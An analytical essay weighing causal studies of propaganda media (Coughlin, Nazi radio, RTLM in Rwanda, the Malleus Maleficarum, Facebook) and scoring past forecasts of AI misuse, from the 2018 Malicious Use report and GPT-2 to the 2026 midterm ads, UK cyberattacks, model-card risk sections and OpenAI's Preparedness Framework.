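These figures measure Coughlin's influence rather than harm, because campaigning against a president is not misuse. His later broadcasts are more relevant. Cities with a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and counties where the signal was stronger by a similar amount bought about 17 per cent fewer war bonds per person in 1944. The Bund had branches in only 54 cities, so the first result depends on few cases. The evidence for a lasting effect on attitudes to Jews is weak. In surveys between 1964 and 1992, people in counties that had received a stronger signal reported feelings towards Jews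 that were about one point colder on a 100-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant when only counties in the same state were compared.

Roosevelt's estimated loss of votes was larger in 1944 than in 1936, although Coughlin had by then been off the air for four years. His listeners may have stayed loyal to his views, but the estimate may also reflect some other difference between counties, such as how residents felt about the war.

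### One network, two governments

Germany provides a better test because the message on the radio changed abruptly while the transmitters barely changed. From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast political news that favoured itself, and it kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before he became chancellor at the end of January 1933, but he spoke on it 16 times in the next five weeks.

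*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared the Nazi vote in more than 900 districts with stronger and weaker radio reception. Where reception was good, the Nazi vote had grown more slowly at the September 1930 election but faster at the March 1933 election. The paper estimated that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 per cent in 1933 instead of 43.9.

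The reversal is the most convincing part of this evidence. Districts with good reception tended to be more urban and better off, but such a permanent difference could not easily explain both results, though it could explain one. The design still has weaknesses. Much of Germany is too flat for hills to create enough variation in reception, so Adena and colleagues also relied on distance from the transmitters, which stood in or near big cities. They controlled for city size and distance to the nearest large city, but these controls may miss other relevant differences. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democrats' meetings before the March election. If they did more of this where reception was good, the estimated effect of radio would include some of the effects of terror.

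Joseph Goebbels said in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Even if the estimate by Adena and colleagues is accurate, radio's effect was much smaller than he claimed. They attribute 2.9 percentage points of the Nazi vote share to radio, about a quarter of what the party gained between November 1932 and March 1933.

The researchers then examined radio's effects once the dictatorship was secure. Cities where the signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1937 had 21 per cent more deportations of Jews before 1942, and their residents sent 22 per cent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. They argue that most of these early deportations began when neighbours denounced someone, which would make them a measure of residents' actions as well as the state's. They found no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party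 officials organised.

The effect of Nazi radio varied widely between towns. In towns that had murdered their Jewish residents during the Black Death, it was roughly three times the average. In towns that had a Jewish community at that time but did not murder its members, a stronger signal was associated with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to distrust the regime more. A massacre nearly six centuries earlier is a very indirect measure of attitudes in 1937, but radio also had more effect in places where an extreme nationalist party had done well in 1924, which is a more direct measure.

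The harm from a new medium is difficult to forecast from the number of people it reaches. An engineer in 1930 who correctly predicted the spread of radio sets might still not have known whether they would help or hurt the Nazis, because that depended on who would control the stations and what listeners already believed.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu extremists founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. During the 1994 genocide, it called on Hutus to exterminate the Tutsi minority. The perpetrators killed at least 500,000 Tutsis in about three months. RTLM's owners wanted this result, so the case is evidence of how much harm a medium can do, but not of a failure to anticipate misuse.

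Because Rwanda is extremely hilly, neighbouring villages could have very different radio reception. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, calculated what share of each village was covered by the signal of RTLM, a radio station that incited genocide, and compared it with the number of people there whom courts later prosecuted for violence. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 per cent more people took part. Reception of another station that did not incite genocide had no such effect.

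Courts prosecuted about 509,000 people, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 of these cases, or 10 per cent, to RTLM. About 22,000 of the 51,000 involved organised violence, mostly by militias. Reception in the village itself directly caused only about 6,000 of those. Reception in neighbouring villages caused the other 16,000, probably because militiamen who heard the broadcasts went out and recruited others. Counting listeners would therefore have missed most of the station's effect on the militias.

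The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed perpetrators, thought radio was less important than its reputation suggested. He concluded that RTLM set off a limited number of attacks, spurred on some key people and reinforced what local leaders were already telling their neighbours. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), which discusses an early version of the statistical work, points out that Straus's main argument was that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. An estimate of the average effect cannot disprove this, because every village in the data was in a country where the government was organising a genocide. The statistical results are broadly compatible with Straus's account. If RTLM caused a tenth of the participation, most of it had other causes, and the large effect on neighbouring villages fits his view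 that the station worked through a few local organisers.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, made a more damaging criticism, that people in villages with good reception did not necessarily listen. Adena and colleagues could check their signal estimates against records of who paid for a radio licence, but nobody has comparable local figures for RTLM. Coverage was also poor almost everywhere. The signal reached only 10 per cent of the area in the median village, and at least half the area in just 104 of 1,065 villages. Danning also found that knowing a village's reception did not help to predict participation in the genocide in villages that had not been used to fit the model.

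The lack of listening data is a serious gap. But if reception were merely a noisy measure of listening, the noise would normally make a real effect look smaller, so it does not explain why reception and prosecutions were correlated. The prediction test is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds, since a real cause can be too weak to improve predictions much when many other things are driving the violence. The figure of 51,000 is best treated as an estimate with a wide margin of error, partly because it counts prosecutions, which depended on survivors and neighbours coming forward.

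### Manuals for witch-hunters

Books are harder to study in this way because hills don't stop them from spreading, but a team of sociologists tried to measure the effect of witch-hunting manuals, chiefly the *Malleus Maleficarum*, Heinrich Kramer's guide for judges. They assembled records for 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1679, and examined what made a city more likely to hold its first witch trial. About a quarter of the cities held at least one.

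The odds of a first trial were about 30 per cent higher when printers had issued nearly three editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years than when they had issued one. If a quarter of the cities held a first trial at some point in two and a half centuries, the chance in any one year was only roughly one in a thousand, and a 30 per cent increase would raise it to 1.3 in a thousand.

This result is weaker than the radio results because it hardly compares places. The number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the result shows that first trials were more common in periods when printers were producing the book. Anything else that changed over the same periods could explain the pattern. The sociologists also tested whether cities closer to the presses were more likely to start trials, which would have been better evidence, but found no relationship. They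 think this is because they know where the books were printed but not where the copies went.

Printers may also have printed the *Malleus* because interest in witches was already growing. The sociologists reply that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. That would be a good answer if printers sold only to local readers, but they sold their books across the region.

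The evidence that cities copied each other is stronger. A city was more likely to hold its first trial if nearby cities had recently held trials, and much more likely if it traded with other well-connected cities. Self-governing cities were more likely to start trials, while members of the Hanseatic League, a merchants' alliance, were less likely to. Bad weather, which historians often blame for witch-hunts, made no difference. Officials are also known to have used the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when considering charges against residents, and the authorities in Trier cited it in the early 1580s to justify their trials.

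Before Gutenberg set up his press, theologians and inquisitors had already developed the belief behind the witch trials, that witches belonged to a conspiracy with the devil. Few people outside their circles knew of it until print carried it to town magistrates, who had the power to act on it. A printer in 1480 who asked what harm his customers might invent would have missed the most dangerous idea he could print, because it already existed in manuscript.

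### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz applied a similar approach to social media in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021). They compared the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party, with attacks on refugees in German towns. In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. News about refugees could have caused both the posts and the attacks, so they also examined internet and Facebook outages. The link largely disappeared during outages, which is hard to explain if the news alone was responsible.

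Facebook did not publish the number of users in each town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated it partly from the followers of a Nutella page. The choice is sensible because liking Nutella has little to do with politics, but it leaves their work open to the objection Danning made about Rwanda. Major outages are also rare, so the most persuasive comparison rests on only a few.

Existing hostility seems to matter online as it did on German radio. Danning cites a 2015 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that broadband's arrival in the United States increased racial hate crimes only in areas where racism was already more common.

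### Counting only the bad cases

Coughlin, Goebbels and RTLM attracted researchers because they were notorious, so their broadcasts were probably more harmful on average than radio in general. The other studies Danning lists have much more mixed results. One researcher found less collective violence in parts of Africa where more people owned radios. Mobile phone coverage was associated with more violence in Africa but with fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. Access to West German television had no detectable effect on protests in East Germany.

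The same methods can detect benefits. During the Second World War, sunspots sometimes disrupted the BBC's broadcasts to Italy, and economists have used these interruptions to link better reception with more resistance activity. In Germany, the estimate for 1930 implies that radio kept about 4 per cent of voters from supporting the Nazis, at least for a time. But the studies measure that benefit and the harm after 1933 in votes, deportations and letters, which cannot be added together. They also do not estimate the value of the weather reports, music and news that most people bought a radio to hear, so they cannot settle whether a medium did more harm than good.

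## Forecasts of misuse checked against what happened

Some written forecasts of misuse are now old enough for a later reader to mark them right or wrong.

### Forecasts about the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and several colleagues collected predictions about the telephone made between 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and the Second World War. They compared the predictions with what had happened since and asked why some had gone wrong. Pool published the results in a 1983 book, *Forecasting the Telephone*.

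The people building telephone systems made the best forecasts. In 1878, when a typical customer had a private wire between two buildings, Bell described to investors a network that would join homes, shops and offices through central exchanges and eventually connect cities. A year later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. Preece understood the technology but wasn't selling telephones. Pool thought the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis, and Bell and his partners needed both to stay in business.

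Some of the worst forecasts were about crime. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would help defeat it, but the system's developers and experts in law enforcement made no such claim. The telephone let householders call the police, but it also let bookmakers take bets. The people who overlooked such misuse were mostly the telephone's admirers rather than its builders, which counts against the idealized-user assumption.

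A developer who never promised an end to crime doesn't deserve much credit for that, because they may not have thought about crime at all. Nuisance calls had begun by 1884, when a trade journal reported that someone in Providence, Rhode Island, was telephoning undertakers and ordering coffins for people who were still alive. The builders' good record may also be partly due to selection, since historians read Bell's letter because his company succeeded. Bell also helped to make his own forecast come true.

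How accurate a forecast seems also depends on when it is checked. A post on ibiblio recommends Pool's book but points out that mobile phones have continued to change the telephone, so a "retrospective" assessment in 1983 was premature. A prediction in 1910 that swindlers would call millions of strangers a day would have seemed wrong for most of the century.

### The 2018 list

In February 2017, researchers met in Oxford to discuss what "bad actors" might do with AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the results a year later. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, so some of the people building AI were describing its possible misuses well before it had a mass market.

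"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, by early 2023. It lists 19 kinds of misuse: eight digital, five physical and six political. The digital ones include personalised phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) and automated discovery of software flaws. The physical ones include drone swarms, and the political ones include faked videos of state leaders. In one of the four short stories that illustrate the list, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside recognises a finance minister and explodes, killing her.

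Brundage and colleagues warned that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and that people would invent misuses the scenarios did not include. They also made their predictions conditional on nobody developing adequate defences. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the scenarios very hard to prove wrong. The overall prediction, that malicious use would increase as AI spread through society, is also hard to prove wrong because it would be true of almost any technology.

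Some of the scenarios came true within the five years. In one story, police arrest a man because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. In the month the report appeared, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang, in western China, that collected data on residents and picked out people for investigation. The story was hardly a prediction, since such a system was already in use, and the report said that some of its misuses were already happening on a small scale. The scenario involving a robot assassin has not come true.

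None of the 19 misuses involves sexual imagery. The subject comes up only once, near the end of the discussion of politics, where Brundage and colleagues mention that people had begun using face-swapping software on "adult videos" in late 2017. They treat these videos as an early sign that the public would stop trusting what it saw. They do not discuss the harm to the women whose faces appeared in them, although a census of deepfake videos (realistic fakes made with AI) found a year later that 96 per cent were pornographic.

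These forecasters spent a hundred pages on criminals, terrorists and dictators, so they had not idealized AI's users. But they too imagined a particular kind of user, a skilled attacker with a political or financial motive, and that assumption was a poor guide to what ordinary men would do with photographs of women they knew.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse.

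When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its earlier warning was therefore a false alarm as a forecast about GPT-2. OpenAI had not said how much misuse it expected or by when, so it is impossible to tell how wrong the forecast was.

There is some evidence that the staged release was not what prevented the misuse. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, and no flood of fake news followed. GPT-2 tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist could get better work from a cheap human writer. People may also have misused it without anyone noticing, since short machine-written posts are hard to recognise.

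OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 made more sense for later, better models, but it was still partly wrong about the kind of misuse. In its 2022 review of GPT-3, the next model, OpenAI reported catching people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation.

### Ranking future crimes

News of GPT-2 broke while 31 people were at a two-day workshop on AI and future crime at University College London (UCL). Fourteen were academics, ten came from government, defence and the police, and seven came from private companies. They were asked to look as far as 15 years ahead and to include harmful acts that were not yet illegal.

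Small groups sorted the crimes on four scales: harm to victims, benefit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers averaged the results and combined them in one score:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + criminal benefit)

Because severity was the smaller of the two sums, a crime ranked highly only if it was both likely to succeed and serious. Suppose a crime scores 1.5 for achievability and 1 for difficulty of defeat, but −1 for harm and 0.5 for benefit, where zero is average. The sums are 2.5 and −0.5, so its severity is −0.5, and making the crime easier would not raise it.

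UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), reported a ranking of 20 AI-enabled crimes. Fake audio and video ranked highest. The other five crimes in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Burglar robots, fake reviews and forged art were among the six that worried participants least.

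The participants' first choice was a good one. In 2024 fraudsters used deepfakes of an engineering firm's executives on a video call to steal about $25 million from its Hong Kong office. The participants had expected criminals using impersonation for money to find individuals easier targets than institutions, so they anticipated the crime but may have underestimated how much it could earn.

Sexual imagery is missing again, and this time the participants' low harm score for AI-assisted stalking shows why. They accepted that stalking was extremely damaging to its victims, but scored it low because they thought it focused on one person at a time and had "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". By the same reasoning, a fake nude of one woman would rank low. But software that makes one such picture can make a million of different people, so the harm can be both personal and widespread. The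 workshop's method was best at finding crimes in which a single attacker hurts many people, and it did badly when the harm came from many separate attackers with one victim each.

The ranking doesn't estimate how often any of the crimes would happen, so it can't be scored as strictly as a numerical forecast. It also looks ahead to 2034, so there is plenty of time in which the crimes involving driverless vehicles could still happen.

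### The election deepfakes that mostly didn't come

The clearest case of overprediction concerns the 2024 elections, held in more than 60 countries. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies".

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content from that year's elections around the world. For each case, they identified what AI had been used for and estimated the cost of producing similar content without it.

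Half of the 78 uses of AI in WIRED's database were not deceptive. The other 39 were meant to deceive, but Reason quotes the finding that similar content would have cost "no more than a few hundred dollars" to make without AI. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, because he thinks people often share political material to signal which side they are on.

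The most famous American example was a phone call in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes. But PolitiFact also quotes the researcher Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

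There are two reasons to be careful with the 78 cases. WIRED could record only the uses that somebody noticed, and it would have missed many that circulated in private messages. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were evaluating their own forecast. But those who did predict an apocalypse expected a flood of fakes that nobody could miss. Even if WIRED found only one case in a hundred, 7,800 cases across more than 60 countries would fall well short of that.

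### The 2026 midterms

By one count, American political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90 per cent of the ads.

The multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on AI-generated ads in 2024. The growth during the autumn is more informative. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) appeared in early October. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 such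 ads.

Not all of this was misuse. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. More than 70 per cent of the videos carried no AI disclosure, but Ridout and Franz blamed a patchwork of state laws that did not require one from many campaigns. AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026). Voters could easily mistake such pictures for photographs, though campaigns were making misleading pictures of their opponents long before AI.

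The forecasts for 2024 were therefore early about the quantity and wrong about who would be responsible. They typically warned of foreign agents or anonymous hoaxers, but in 2026 the money came from campaigns and their allies, who bought their airtime openly, as Charles Coughlin had. They paid $187 million to show the ads, but that figure doesn't measure how many voters the ads deceived.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that political consultants and influencers used AI differently from how journalists and fact-checkers had expected. They tended to make its use obvious or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden smear might bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Kapoor and Narayanan instead emphasised how cheaply people could already make fakes. The paper's explanation only partly fits the midterms, since many of the ads attacked opponents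 and most did not mention AI. The campaigns may have decided that the risk to their reputations was small.

### Wrong or only early?

Cyberattacks are the best evidence that a warning can be early without being wrong. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, more frequent and possible for less skilled people. They knew of no documented attack that had used AI, though they cited a 2017 survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected one within 12 months. Nobody could check that forecast properly, because a phishing email written by AI looks much like one written by a person or a simple script.

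On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. The agency stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that AI had only made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This closely matches the 2018 report's prediction, but it came three and a half years after the report's five-year horizon ended.

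The order of events in one of the 2018 stories was roughly right. In it, big companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and a year or two later criminals use the same methods against everybody else. In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The 2018 story also describes ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices, which is much worse than anything the NCSC reported.

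On 3 November Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had not yet seen attacks increase along with the number of known flaws. Three weeks later the agency announced a rise that had begun in September, so it was already under way when officials were predicting it. Because such a rise can take months to detect, OpenAI's failure to find misuse of GPT-2 after nine months should be treated with some caution.

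The NCSC did not publish a number with its "marked rise", and an agency whose job is to make people take security seriously has reason to sound worried. Its forecast in *Cyber chief* will be easier to check, because the agency warned that AI-powered attacks would hit critical infrastructure in the UK within two years, by November 2028.

The cyberattacks also show a weakness in the argument about election deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that people could have made the 2024 fakes cheaply without AI. The NCSC likewise found that AI gave the typical attacker no new capability, yet attacks still rose because AI let attackers do the same things faster and more cheaply, and therefore more often. If a fake costs $300 to make by hand and $1 with AI, the same budget buys 300 times as many. Whether anyone would make that many depends on demand, which may be much greater for stolen money than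 for political lies.

Calling a forecast "early" can easily become an excuse, because a forecast with no deadline can never be proven wrong. The fairest approach is to score each forecast against its own time horizon and record separately whether the misuse appeared later. In the table below, a hit is a predicted misuse that appeared within the forecast's horizon, and a miss is a misuse that appeared but that the forecasters had left out.

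| Predicted misuse | Stated horizon | What happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States use AI surveillance against dissent (Brundage and colleagues) | About 2023 | Already happening in Xinjiang in 2018 | Hit, but an easy one |
| AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more common (Brundage and colleagues) | About 2023 | Marked rise in the UK from September 2026 | Late |
| People use GPT-2 for fake news, abuse and spam (OpenAI) | None | No strong evidence by November 2019 | False alarm |
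| Criminals impersonate people with fake audio and video (UCL workshop) | 2034 | Large frauds by 2024 | Hit |
| Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons (UCL workshop) | 2034 | Not yet an established form of attack | Not yet due |
| AI fakes destabilise elections (World Economic Forum and others) | 2024 | 78 recorded uses, half of them not deceptive | False alarm |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | On neither list | The main use of deepfake video by 2019 | Miss |

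Seven rows are too few for a reliable rate, and splitting the forecasts up differently would change the totals. But these forecasters erred in both directions, expecting some misuse too soon and overlooking one of the most common kinds altogether. If they had simply thought too well of people, they should only have underestimated misuse. Most were researchers who had set out to think about misuse, so their record is weak evidence about the average product team.

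### Warnings that people act on

Some of the false alarms may have been good warnings. Suppose an expert predicts 1,000 attacks, companies improve their defences, and 100 attacks follow. The total does not show whether the defences prevented 900 attacks or the expert exaggerated by a factor of ten. A warning that prevents the attacks it predicts is an example of Merton's self-defeating prediction. Because of this effect, checking forecasts against outcomes favours experts whose warnings were ignored.

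The problem affects most of the forecasts in the table. Brundage and colleagues described what would happen without adequate defences, so better defences would make their scenarios less likely without making the forecast wrong. They thought the crackdown on deepfakes by Reddit and other sites in early 2018 had probably slowed the spread of the software a little. After the fake Biden call, American regulators ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and the consultant who commissioned the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. These measures may be why nobody repeated the call, or there may have been little demand for a second one.

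Researchers can sometimes separate the two explanations by finding people who did not act on the warning. The Brown University copy of GPT-2 unintentionally created such a case by making available a model that OpenAI was still withholding. The attacks of autumn 2026 allow a better test. The NCSC says AI has left organisations that neglect basic security with less room for error. If its earlier warnings were sound, organisations that followed its advice should have suffered far fewer successful attacks than similar ones that did not.

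## What AI developers write and say about misuse before release

The researchers who met in Oxford and at UCL set out to think about misuse. Most people who build AI models have other work to do, and if they write about misuse at all, they usually do so in the documentation they publish with the model. These documents often have a section for risks, so leaving misuse out of that section is better evidence of an oversight than leaving it out of a launch speech.

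### Half a million model cards

Hugging Face is a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share AI models. Anyone who uploads a model can attach a model card, a short document explaining what the model is for, how well it works and what might go wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse.

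Only 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, had such a section. About 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the site's template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards, about one in 48 of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks, but developers had copied so much from each other that only 2,863 distinct risks remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

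Rao and colleagues sorted these risks by type and compared them with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks named in 43 academic and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms reported in the news, held 869 incidents in January 2025.

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' listed risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | Over 22% |
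| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic output (44 per cent of mentions) and technical failures (37 per cent). These were sensible worries, since the same two types made up about half of the recorded incidents. But developers rarely mentioned that someone might use the model against another person. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents, nearly four times the share of developers' mentions that concerned any malicious use.

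Four per cent of 37,401 is about 1,500 mentions. Even if each came from a different card, only about one card in 300 would have warned of malicious use.

Some developers' warnings about misuse were too vague to be useful. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk that the model "outputs realistic faces". That could mean fake endorsements, scams or non-consensual intimate imagery, and each would need a different precaution.

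The share of risks that concerned malicious use rose fourfold between 2022 and 2024. Rao and colleagues think this was because more models could handle images and sound as well as text. Over the same period, the share of model cards with any risk section fell from 17 to 14 per cent.

### How much the percentages prove

Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers both have a blind spot for malicious use. The evidence against researchers is weak, because malicious use makes up 17 per cent of the risks they listed, not far below its 22 per cent share of incidents. Rao and colleagues used human labels for the researchers' risks but had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the incidents. When tested on the researchers' risks, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 83 per cent of the time. Its most common error, made on 32 of 967 risks, was to classify a risk as malicious use when people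 had put it in another category. If it made the same error with the incidents, that could account for more than half of the gap between 17 and 22 per cent.

The gap between developers and incidents is much larger, but the two figures measure different things. A developer who lists nineteen technical faults and one misuse has foreseen that misuse, even though it makes up only 5 per cent of the list. Adding another fault would lower the share without making the developer any more naive. The cards also don't show how common developers expected each problem to be, so they can show which misuses developers failed to foresee, but not whether developers underestimated the ones they listed.

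The incidents come from news reports, and reporters are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a program that mislabels long sentences. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) attributes 30.9 per cent of incidents to irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance. This category is wider than misuse, because someone who trusts a chatbot too much is not trying to harm anyone.

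Most of the developers on Hugging Face do not work at leading AI companies either. A student who adapts a model to sort film reviews has little reason to discuss fraud, and for models like that, 4 per cent may be about right. Most of the frauds could involve just a few programs that generate faces, voices or text. A better test would check whether the developers of the models used in the recorded incidents had warned of that misuse. The data also end before the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026.

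The 4 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain, because Rao and colleagues describe it as a share of all 37,401 mentions but give the same percentages for the list without duplicates.

These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if a third of the incidents filed under malicious use belonged elsewhere, the category's share would still be about 15 per cent. The study is good evidence that most people who upload models do not write down how others might misuse them, but weaker evidence of what they believe, since a developer in a hurry may leave the template unfilled.

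### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI had thought about misuse for longer than most developers. It began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, its text-writing model, in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the next two years and describes where the company's expectations had been wrong. Miles Brundage, the review's first author, was also the first author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

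OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected from its own and others' research, such as misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malware written with Codex, a related coding model. It then caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI wrote that it had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had anticipated others that it "didn't expect to be so prevalent", which is almost exactly the distinction between unforeseen and underestimated misuse. Its two examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

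OpenAI named spam as a danger when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, but it concentrated on propaganda and underestimated the medical spam, even though people had been selling quack remedies through new media since at least John Brinkley's radio station. The racist role-play seems closer to unforeseen misuse. It broke OpenAI's rules, though it is unclear from the review whether it harmed anyone besides the people who asked for it.

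OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk. This is Merton's error of expecting the future to resemble the past. Evidence from Facebook had already pointed to short posts, which the Russian group that interfered in the 2016 election had published in large numbers.

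OpenAI had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse, and it admitted that it took longer to deal with some cases because it had no clear policy on them. It had also treated GPT-3 as an internal research project at first and filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have.

The review is the clearest admission of this kind by an AI developer, but it gives neither the number of users nor figures for each type of misuse, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI underestimated medical spam by a factor of two or a hundred. It also covers only the misuse OpenAI caught, with systems it had first built to find something else. OpenAI had recently opened GPT-3 to the public without a waiting list, so it had a reason to present its mistakes as lessons already learned.

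OpenAI expected people to abuse GPT-3 and spent money on stopping them, so the idealized-user assumption does not describe its mistake very well. The company imagined a propagandist with a political plan, much like the skilled attackers in the 2018 report, but many of the people it caught had pettier aims.

### Misuse that can stop a release

Leading AI companies now publish frameworks that explain which dangers could make them hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses that run into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

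1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the model to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can test for the capability.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the threshold.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Two kinds of misuse met all five criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. OpenAI also tracks AI that speeds up AI research, but its main concern there is losing control of the technology. If a model reaches the "High" level for either kind of misuse, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. For biology, "High" means that the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have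 safeguards during development, and must stop development until it has specified them.

Political manipulation is no longer on this list. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion, but in 2025 the company decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It now forbids people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigates influence operations after release. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

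Ordinary fraud falls far short of the threshold. The 2024 deepfake fraud in Hong Kong cost about $25 million, so it would take 4,000 frauds of that size to do even $100 billion of damage. They would be separate crimes with separate victims, many of whom might eventually get some money back.

OpenAI gives two reasons for ranking misuse by severity instead of frequency. It wants the worst risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and it points out that it cannot learn from past use about harms that have never happened. The second reason is strong, because a company that prepared only for the misuse it had already seen would have been ready for medical spam but not for an engineered epidemic.

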